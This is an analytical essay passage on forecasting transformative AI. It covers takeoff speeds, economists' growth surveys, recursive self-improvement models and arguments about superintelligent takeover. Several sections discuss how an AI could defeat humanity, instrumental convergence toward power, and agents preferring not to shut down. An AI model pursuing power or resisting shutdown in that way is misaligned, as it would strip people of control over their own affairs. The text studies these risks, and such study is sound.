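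Howe recorded the predictions before the data existed. This matters because, as Barez and colleagues note, nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers find the early sign after training and then look for it in saved copies of the model. Howe also found that the method could fail in an artificial language where tracking the preceding word was useful in itself. The component appeared in all ten runs in which induction was blocked, so all ten warnings were false. A stricter rule, based on more of the mechanism, produced no false alarms.

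These results are good evidence that sudden abilities aren't inherently unpredictable, but much weaker evidence that anyone can predict the ones that matter for transformative AI. Howe's method requires that researchers have already named an ability and understand how it works inside the model, and nobody has that understanding of the ability to run an AI research programme.

### Was September 2026 the alarm?

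On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs, which rarely agree, all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

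This counts against the prediction in Yudkowsky's essay that when only the last piece of AGI was missing, the heads of major research groups would still be writing articles about the folly of worrying. Either that last stage hadn't begun in September, or he was wrong about how they would behave. The speed of the response also suggests that the rivals had been ready to say this and needed somebody to go first, like the students in the smoke.

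The call still falls short of the "unmistakable sign" of AGI "that everyone knows and agrees on", which he said would never come. It also did not follow from a single AI result that settled the question. That same weekend, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, questioned whether the call was a turning point, since other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

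The months before the September call fit Grace's account better. Concern rose in steps, and people with reputations to lose made it easier for others to speak. In January Amodei published a warning about AI, which Kahn (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A few days before the call, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

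But we can learn little about dates from a call to slow down. If a system as dangerous as Amodei fears arrives in 2027, people will say the warning came months ahead, but if it arrives in the 2040s, they may remember September 2026 as a false alarm. The call would have sounded the same either way, so Yudkowsky's argument still holds on the narrower question of timing.

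## The case that the outcome is easier to foresee than the path

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive, but he is very confident about the outcome. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would wipe out humanity, whoever built it. On their view, contrary to the usual one, the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it.

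They separate hard calls from easy calls. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their examples. We know that an ice cube dropped into hot water will have melted ten minutes later, even though we can't calculate where each molecule will be. We also know that any given lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, even though we can't predict the winning numbers. If the lottery draws six numbers out of 49, there are about 14 million possible tickets, so someone who knows nothing about the draw can be 99.99999% sure that a given ticket will lose.

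Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives an older version of the idea. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict before getting into the car that they will arrive. In chess, his best guess at the champion Garry Kasparov's next move would be the same as his guess for a lesser grandmaster in the same position, because in both cases he would guess the best move that he, Yudkowsky, could find. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his prediction of who will win.

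### What an easy call needs

An outcome is an easy call only if nearly all paths lead to it. Ice melts in hot water because the two reach the same equilibrium whatever path each molecule takes. Physical limits rule outcomes out, so a forecaster who knows nothing about a spacecraft's engineers can still be sure it won't outrun light. The prediction about the drive to the airport depends on the friend being a strong optimiser with a known goal, meaning someone who is good at steering events towards a result the forecaster already knows. If the friend secretly wanted Yudkowsky to miss his flight, the friend's skill would make him less likely to arrive on time.

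Chess ratings show how strong such a prediction can be. If two players have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

An amateur rated 1,500 can expect about one point in 100,000 games against an engine rated 3,500.

But this assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that each missing pawn lowers an engine's rating by about 200 points, so an engine without its queen would play at about 1,500. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would then be expected to score 99.7% against it, compared with 0.3% against the engine with all its pieces. Engines trained for such handicaps have since done better than this rough estimate suggests, but a forecaster still needs to know the starting position to predict the winner.

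Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an easy call that a superintelligence could win a conflict with humanity, even though humanity would start with the factories, the armies and the power stations. Unlike chess, the real world has no agreed list of legal moves, and they expect a superintelligence to use technology that people didn't know was possible, just as the Aztecs didn't know guns were possible. It would also need only one of many routes to work. Quirk agrees. The prediction is convincing for an AI far beyond human ability, but less so for one that is only somewhat ahead and might still be at a serious disadvantage in resources.

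### The disputed goal

The rules of chess define a chess engine's goal. Developers have no such direct control over an AI's goals, because they train it by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, without understanding what goals it acquires. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, arguing that aliens who watched early humans evolve to like calorie-rich food would have struggled to predict that humans would invent ice cream.

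If AI goals are that hard to predict, the airport example doesn't apply, because the passenger doesn't know where the driver wants to go. The book's conclusion then depends on reasoning like that in the lottery example. Very few of the goals an AI might end up with would require keeping humans alive, so humanity almost certainly loses. This argument holds only if training is about as random as a lottery draw, but AI developers try to make some goals much more likely than others, using text full of human values. A reader quoted in *The title is reasonable* calls it "extremely not obvious" that most AI minds we could expect wouldn't care about humans. Quirk also doubts that an AI would certainly choose to defeat humanity, or that it wouldn't serve its creators.

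Quirk searched Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the phrase "easy call" and listed the results. Several of the calls have already come true, all of them about what machines can do. Chess programs learned not to throw away their queens, and AI learned to predict how some proteins fold. The calls about what a superintelligence would want remain untested. By the book's own argument, nobody can test them safely in advance, because a superintelligence capable of killing everyone must behave well on the first try. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the book on similar grounds in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The list also includes an easy call that failed, the prediction anyone would have made in 1972 that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her plane broke up in the air. She survived, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a reason for hope.

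Even a forecaster who knew that developers had solved alignment could not predict the outcome. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue against the common view that the outcome depends entirely on whether AI systems are aligned with human aims. AI that does as it is told could still help a small group seize power or develop new weapons of mass destruction. Their list of challenges has a heading for "unknown unknowns", so they don't regard it as complete.

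### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) proposed a way to predict an intelligent agent's behavior without knowing its goal. Some things, such as survival, resources, information and self-improvement, are useful for almost any goal, so the agent will probably pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. This idea is called instrumental convergence. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Later writers often sum up the list of useful things as power.

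Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that they will. If one option lets an agent bring about everything a second option would, and more, then the best result available under the first is at least as good as the best under the second, whatever the agent's goal. An agent that cares only about results therefore never has a reason to prefer the second option.

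In most real choices, neither option makes possible everything the other does. Control of a shipping company and control of a newspaper, for example, allow different things, and which counts as more power depends on what the agent wants. A forecaster therefore still needs to know the agent's goal. For this reason, Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may be of little use for prediction in general. It is more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent with that much power could achieve nearly anything the other options would allow. In this one respect, contrary to the usual pattern, an AI becomes easier to predict as it becomes more powerful.

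Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the strongest recent case against drawing frightening conclusions from such results. He points out that people slide between three claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses control.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but most of its defenders argue only for the first.

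He also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down or keep running and settle in whichever of nine other states it likes best. If you know nothing about how it values these ten states, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 90% chance that it will prefer to keep running. Turner and colleagues proved a far more general result of this kind, and conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

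Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. With 91 such states against the same nine alternatives, the same reasoning gives a 91% chance that the agent will enter Dreamland and stay there. It is much more plausible that counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do than that developers have found a very easy fix for dangerous AI. Thorstad adds that he would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and that the number of possible crimes exceeding the number of possible kindnesses is no reason to think he was lucky to end up with these values.

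These objections seriously weaken arguments that count goals, including the lottery version. They don't affect Tarsney's point about larger sets, because it holds for every goal, not just most of them. But a takeover rules out at least one outcome, the one in which people keep control of their own affairs. If an AI cares enough about that outcome, taking over doesn't give it a larger set of the things it wants, and a forecaster can no longer use Tarsney's reasoning to predict what it will do.

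Thorstad is more optimistic than his evidence allows about whether AI systems will care. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a bad plan described to it, but it is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do when it had something to gain. So even on the reversed view, the system's goals are hard to predict in either direction.

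### Copied workers and competitive wages

Hanson, who criticised Vinge's claim in the 1990s that the aftermath was "unknowable", later tried to describe one possible aftermath in detail. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. He called these emulations "ems" and applied standard economics to a society made up mostly of them.

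Hanson's central prediction is that em wages will settle at about the cost of the hardware. As long as an em earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another copy, so the copying continues until wages reach that equilibrium. The forecaster doesn't need to know who makes the copies or what work they do. Hanson used this and similar reasoning to predict a crowded world of ems working for near-subsistence wages, in an economy that might double every month or so, while humans who owned assets grew rich from their investments.

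Hanson's main assumption looks weak in 2026, because the leading AI systems were trained on data, not copied from scanned brains. But his wage argument doesn't depend on scanned brains. If software can do a job as well as a person, competition will eventually hold the pay for that job close to the cost of running the software. That cost could stay high for some time if computing power is scarce. Governments could also keep pay above that level by restricting copies of the software or protecting jobs, as they already do with minimum wages and professional licences. Hanson's method can be used to predict where a market would go if people left it alone, and his more detailed predictions depend on people leaving it alone.

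### Physical limits and build times

Forecasters often claim that superhuman AI would produce near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a few years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought carefully about how capable AI might become but have barely considered how difficult these technologies are to build. It recommends choosing a specific technology, specifying the number and abilities of the AI workers, and estimating how long they would take to build it.

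Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 how well this can work. He derived an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here *v*ₑ is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the mass of the fuelled rocket and *m*₁ its mass once the fuel is gone. Escaping Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen produce exhaust at about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the fuelled rocket must weigh about 12 times as much as the empty one, ignoring gravity and air resistance during the climb. Gunpowder exhaust reaches only about 1 kilometre per second, which raises the ratio to over 70,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore say that liquid fuel would make space travel possible and that gunpowder wouldn't. He couldn't have predicted from the equation that the first rocket to reach space would do so 41 years later, or that it would be a German V-2, a weapon built for bombarding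 cities.

Such successes are easy to find with hindsight, and Epoch AI admits that the method might look worse if failed attempts were counted. It knows of only one public analysis that adds explicit assumptions about AI, by Damon Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system that abundant robot workers could build, and found that it could double in size within weeks.

Physics also limits how long growth like that could last. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and sunlight reaches Earth at about 170,000 terawatts, which is about 13 doublings more. Solar power that matched today's energy use and doubled every month would therefore run out of sunlight on Earth in a little over a year. A forecaster can be sure of that limit without knowing anything about the minds in charge.

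Epoch AI argues that even if nobody can model a superintelligence, researchers can set a lower limit on what it could achieve by analyzing only human-level abilities. If they could show that a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, would build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, it would follow that a billion smarter AIs could do it too. But in a report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and putting it together again could hold back even millions of virtual researchers. Knowing what AIs could build also wouldn't be enough to predict what they or their owners would choose to build.

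### Economists' forecasts of growth

Economists disagree widely about how AI will affect economic growth, even though growth might seem easy to predict because it averages over so many individual decisions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) review the range of estimates in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Anton Korinek models an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour, and in some models growth reaches 30% a year or more.

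These authors assume very different things about AI. Acemoglu considered what he thought was realistic adoption in the near term, while the models of explosive growth assume machines that can do nearly all work. To separate the two issues, Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast growth on the assumption that AI had reached a stated level by 2030. In their "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and these are the median forecasts of annual US growth for 2045 to 2049:

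| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | 80% range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' median forecast is strikingly low for a world in which machines outdo people at most things. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' reasons. Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and robot factories take years to build, and an ageing population or trade wars could offset some of the gains. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports two other explanations from the researchers. The survey displayed historical growth figures prominently, so respondents may have stuck too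 close to them, and even the rapid scenario may fall short of what AI's most bullish observers have in mind.

Agreement about AI progress did little to reduce the economists' disagreement about growth. In their forecasts for 2030, differences over how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for about 16% of the total variance, while differences over how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Fisher and Severini (2025) make a compatible historical argument in *Making AI Inevitable*, that disputes over whether AGI will transform society mostly reflect different views of how technology changes history rather than of the technology itself.

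The survey also comes close to a fair test, which would compare two situations at the same lead time. For growth up to 2030, the economists' pooled forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.36 percentage points if AI progress is slow or moderate and 1.98 if it is rapid, an increase of 46%. Moving the target from 2030 to 2050, with AI progress left open, raises the standard deviation from 1.49 to 2.17, or 45%. So in these economists' judgement, very capable AI makes growth harder to foresee by about as much as twenty more years would. This is evidence for the ordinary view and against the reversed one, though it measures how unsure economists feel, not how wrong they will be.

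Growth may be the wrong thing to forecast. Epoch AI notes that measured GDP growth could fall during full automation, and some survey respondents who expected high growth doubted that there would still be a United States whose growth could be measured.

We can therefore set limits on the aftermath much more confidently than we can describe it, but the limits are very wide. Twenty years of growth at 2.5% a year would make an economy 1.6 times as large, while growth at 30% would make it 190 times as large. Physics and economics can't yet rule out either rate, and they are even less help in predicting who would own the machines or what goals the machines would have.

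Wide bounds are still enough for some decisions. Quirk thinks that if a superintelligence could defeat humanity, nobody should build one, whether the chance that it would is 10%, 50% or 90%. A government that wants to know how to tax an automated economy, or whether its citizens will need jobs, needs narrower bounds.

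## The case that there is no threshold at which foresight fails

Some writers doubt that the arrival of transformative AI will affect foresight in any special way. They expect forecasts to get steadily worse with distance, as they always have, and things that nobody can foresee today to become foreseeable as they get closer. Hanson took this position against Vinge in 1998, writing that he saw no sharp horizon and that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". Another participant in that debate preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on where the observer stands and nobody ever reaches it.

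Lifland's hypothetical 3% monthly chance of something "super crazy" shows how such a horizon moves. At that rate, a forecaster's picture of the world is more likely to be wrong than right after about 23 months. A picture formed in December 2026 would reach that point around November 2028, and one formed a year later would reach it around November 2029. If the monthly risk stays the same, the horizon remains about 23 months away whether or not transformative AI arrives in between.

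People who hold this view disagree about how fast change will come. Some expect decades of gradual change, and others expect a few years of very fast change that would still give visible signs in advance.

### Decades of adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, published the best-known slow version of this case in a 2025 essay. They argue that AI is a "normal technology", meaning that we should treat it like electricity and other powerful general-purpose technologies. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes the three stages they distinguish. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and the adoption of that tool by large numbers of law firms is diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the essay, Narayanan says that AI will have transformative effects "over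 decades".

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains why they don't expect better AI to remove the delay. People change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, while reforming an institution is slow and uncertain. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. An AI can't remove obstacles like this by improving its own design, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't think even recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence.

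Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that anyone can predict AI's effects on society. AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that flattering chatbots encourage. They call the social effects in three to five years "anyone's guess", even if the only change is wider use of abilities that models already have. They would rather governments watch events closely and prepare institutions to adapt than rely on forecasts. To help, they plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early-warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields.

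Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the limit of useful prediction to move forward over time. They say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might look like, but futile to try to predict computers. They likewise describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's but don't try to predict what comes after it, because people in that world will be better placed to do so.

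This works only if those people have time to look. Narayanan and Kapoor say they see no need to look further ahead because they reject fast takeoff. They also thought the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but that judgment looks much less secure now. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points to METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI itself.

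Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their thesis was never about the speed of invention. They wrote that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their views, because its effects would be slow anyway. That is consistent, but most of the data forecasters collect about AI can't test the thesis. Only evidence of very fast adoption, or of serious harm from a system nobody had adopted, would count against it.

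### A doubling before the doubling

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training method behind modern chatbots, made the fast version of this case. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build AI that is merely very powerful, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make. The worse version would already change the world, perhaps by raising economic growth to 50% a year rather than 100%. He expected it to come years before the incredibly powerful version, not months or decades. Incredibly powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening".

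Christiano turned this into a test, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes. A takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. To double in *n* years, output must grow each year by

*g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1

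Output that doubles in eight years grows about 9% a year. The rate is about 19% for a doubling in four years, 41% for two and 100% for one. World output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

"Slow" is a misleading name for this. Bostrom had used it for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, and he would have called one that lasts years moderate. A simple example in *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows how little time Christiano's test can allow. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, that human output stays constant, and that AI output triples every year:

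| Year | AI output at the start, relative to human output | Growth in total output over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 7% |
| 3 | 11% | 20% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Total output grows by 98% in the first four years. If human output also grew by 2% a year, the economy would pass Christiano's test. Yet anyone watching only the growth figures would see nothing unusual in the first year. The 7% in the second year is not far above growth in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Growth first becomes impossible to dismiss when it reaches 20% at the end of the third year, only a year before the one-year doubling begins. Kokotajlo objects more fundamentally that output is the wrong thing to watch, because people could lose control of AI before growth speeds up at all.

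### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks there may be very little time left. In a lecture in Toronto on 10 November, he said there was "really no evidence" that progress would slow in the next four years (Scott, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). He saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a "material risk" within 6 to 18 months. He gave more precise numbers in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published that month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If developers don't slow down, he thinks there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. He put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10% than 1%.

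His reasons are still those of a gradualist. He expects AI to take over more and more of AI development, which increases both the amount and the quality of the labour that goes into it. He doesn't rely on a sudden insight. He also thinks people have had a warning, since by his estimate AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than there had been in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if the same thing happened in machine learning. Machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but AI companies are also investing far more in automating it.

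In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the world Christiano describes remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, except for the timing.

Christiano's doubling test looks much less likely to be useful. At 3% a year, world output grows by about 13% in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled in the following year, no four-year doubling could have come first. The world could still pass the test if people and machines needed several more years after 2027 to build the factories, robots and power stations. Growth might then stay around 19% a year, which doubles output in four years, for long enough before reaching the 100% that doubles it in one. But that four-year doubling would come after superintelligence, too late to be a warning of it.

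Even when Christiano was the leading gradualist, he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his debate with Yudkowsky. He therefore seems to have kept his view of how AI progress works and greatly shortened the warning he expects from it. In 2018 he thought the world would have changed visibly for years before incredibly powerful AI arrived. Now he calls it an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. If one of the best-informed people in the field can't tell, the approach isn't predictable in this respect, even if it is smooth. He also doubts that companies and governments would notice in time that things were going wrong.

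### Speed, scale and direction

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November (Patel, 2026). Erdil said that he differs from Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly over the software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of computing power stays fixed, but AI systems keep finding much more efficient ways to use it for AI research. This continues long enough to produce about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

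Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027 he predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots doing simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. His forecasts are specific for next year and vague for the late 2030s, as we would expect if foresight fades with distance. However, the far date has also moved a lot. When Patel interviewed him and Besiroglu in April 2025, the conversation opened with the claim that AGI would take another three decades. AGI and full automation may not be the same milestone, but his expected wait seems to have fallen by about half in less than two years.

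Williams offers a broader defence of what he calls "responsible AI scepticism", a position he attributes to Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker, among others. Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly and don't predict that progress is about to stall. They expect recursive self-improvement to be slower than its proponents think, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and changes in society to be more gradual. One of Williams's reasons is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so extraordinary predictions need extraordinary evidence. He admits that no argument he knows, including this one, settles the matter, and that sceptics have to accept that the people they doubt may be right.

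Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute speed and scale but not direction. That is substantial agreement, and he thinks it matters a great deal for policy. But it doesn't help much with planning, because a government that knows only the direction can't tell whether it has two years to prepare or twenty.

### Continuous and still too fast

Yudkowsky's main complaint about *Takeoff speeds* was that a process can be continuous without being slow enough to help anyone. When he and Christiano argued about the essay, they mostly disagreed about what would happen before superintelligence rather than after it. Yudkowsky accepted that incredibly powerful AI would have weaker predecessors, but he thought such claims were often true in a way that the people making them hadn't pictured. For example, the first nuclear reactor in Chicago was preceded by a reactor that could almost sustain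 a chain reaction, but it was the same reactor an hour earlier.

The analogy shows that a less powerful version needn't exist for long, but AI may not behave like a reactor. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson used a model of smooth progress driven by computing power to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Assuming that AGI would arrive by 2100, he gave about a 50% chance that this would take less than three years, 25% that it would take less than one year and 10% that it would take less than three months.

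His estimates were longer when he counted only the tasks involved in AI research, and he gave about a 10% chance of less than one year. He expected AI to automate its own development first, so that process would already be well under way by the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks. Someone who can see inside the AI companies would therefore have more warning than someone who watches the economy.

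Faster AI progress would also shorten the forecasting horizon if the risk that something invalidates a forecaster's picture of the world depends on how much AI progresses rather than how many months pass. The 23 months in Lifland's example would shrink to about 11 if AI progressed twice as fast. In Erdil's software-only singularity, where progress would be 20 times as fast, they would shrink to about five weeks, far less than the year a parliament might need to pass a law.

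Gradual change also makes it harder to agree on when to act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that recursive self-improvement won't start at one precise moment, and that people will probably also gradually lose the ability to change course. He still thinks it useful to speak of a point of no return. If he is right, people could pass that point without any one event marking it.

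The decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take would solve most of these problems if AI could do serious harm only after people had deployed it widely. They think risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Christiano disagrees. He told Patel that humans might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor think that keeping AI under control doesn't look particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. Their case for a gradual aftermath depends heavily on this, because slow adoption offers no protection from an AI that its own developers can't control.

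## How feedback in AI research multiplies forecasting error

A simple growth model shows why forecasts might lose accuracy faster when AI systems do the research than when people do, even if nothing in the process is sudden. If accuracy depended only on how far ahead a forecast reaches, it should fall at about the same rate in both cases.

Let *R* be the total research that has gone into AI software so far, and *S* the level of that software, meaning how much a company gets out of each unit of computing power. Suppose that

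*S* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* is the return to research. If *r* is 1, doubling the total research doubles *S*. The same doubling multiplies *S* by 1.7 if *r* is 0.8 and by 2.3 if *r* is 1.2.

Suppose first that people do the research, and that *R* grows at a steady rate as companies hire more of them. If *R* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 1, then *S* = *e*^(*rt*) and log *S* = *rt*. A forecaster's uncertainty about log *S* that comes from not knowing *r* therefore grows only in proportion to time.

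Now suppose that AI does the research, and that software twice as good does it twice as fast:

d*R*/d*t* = *S* = *R*^*r*

For any *r* other than 1, this gives

*S* = (1 + (1 − *r*)*t*)^(*r*/(1 − *r*))

Growth is slower than exponential if *r* is below 1 and exponential if *r* is 1. If *r* is above 1, *S* becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*r* − 1). Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit that the model leaves out must slow growth before then.

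| Who does the research | Time | *S* if *r* = 0.8 | *S* if *r* = 1 | *S* if *r* = 1.2 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.82 | 1.2 |
| AI | 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.65 | 1.88 | 1.3 |
| People | 4 | 25 | 55 | 122 | 5 |
| AI | 4 | 10 | 55 | 15,600 | 1,500 |

These figures are illustrative, and one unit of time is how long *R* would take to grow 2.7-fold at its starting rate, rather than a year. But the lead time is the same in both cases, so this is the kind of difference to look for in a fair test. For small errors around *r* = 1, the error in log *S* grows in proportion to *t* when people do the research, and to *t* + *t*²/2 when AI does it.

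Early data don't help much. At *t* = 0.5, feedback has taken *S* to between 1.46 and 1.88, so a measurement that could be off by 15% in either direction can't distinguish a process that will fizzle out from one that will explode.

The example exaggerates in one respect, because doubling research labour rarely doubles the pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) allows for researchers duplicating each other's work and for experiments that still need computing power. In its median case, twice the labour makes software progress only 1.23 times as fast. If we use that figure, the 1,500-fold range at *t* = 4 shrinks to about 14-fold, which is still nearly three times the range under human research. But Forethought also expects full automation to make software progress about eight times faster from the start, so the errors would build up over fewer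 months.

### When dates are easier than levels

If *r* is clearly above 1, the dates at which *S* reaches a given level are close together even as the levels diverge. *S* reaches 1,000 at *t* = 2.7 if *r* is 1.3. If *r* is 1.1, *S* is only about 30 at that time, but it reaches 1,000 at *t* = 4.7. If *r* is instead between 0.9 and 1.1, an equally wide range that includes 1, the date can be anywhere from *t* = 4.7 to *t* = 11.5.

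This doesn't make the date easier to predict than under human research, where the same two values, 1.1 and 1.3, would put it at 6.3 and 5.3. But the date depends much less on which level of capability the forecaster has in mind. If *r* is 1.3 and AI does the research, *S* goes from 1,000 to a million between *t* = 2.7 and *t* = 3.2. With human research, it would do so between *t* = 5.3 and *t* = 10.6. Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to transform the world, but with strong feedback a forecaster hardly needs to know that to estimate the date. Someone who was sure that *r* was well above 1 could give a fairly precise date for superintelligence and still have no idea how capable AI would be a few weeks before it.

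### Which side of 1?

Current estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. The best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers test every proposed change and measure how much it helps. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts *r* for Stockfish at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is consistent with a value of 1. The paper's median estimates for computer vision and three other areas of software are above 1, but not significantly, and each depends on a single figure for the average rate of progress. For the US economy as a whole, *r* is only about 0.3.

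Forethought starts from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjusts it step by step to fit a world where AI has just automated AI research and computing power has stopped growing:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better software makes AI smarter as well as cheaper to run | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
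| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to invent new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Each step is a reasonable guess, but the result depends heavily on all of them. Leaving out the first adjustment would halve the final figure to 0.6. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would at first keep accelerating.

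In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) tried to estimate *r* using data from OpenAI. The company's computing budget had grown almost fourfold each year and its staff a little more than twofold, while the efficiency of training language models in general had roughly tripled. Computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so these figures put *r* just below 1. But if only research labour grows, just its one-third share counts, and *r* is effectively about 0.3. The same correction puts all their other estimates below 1 too.

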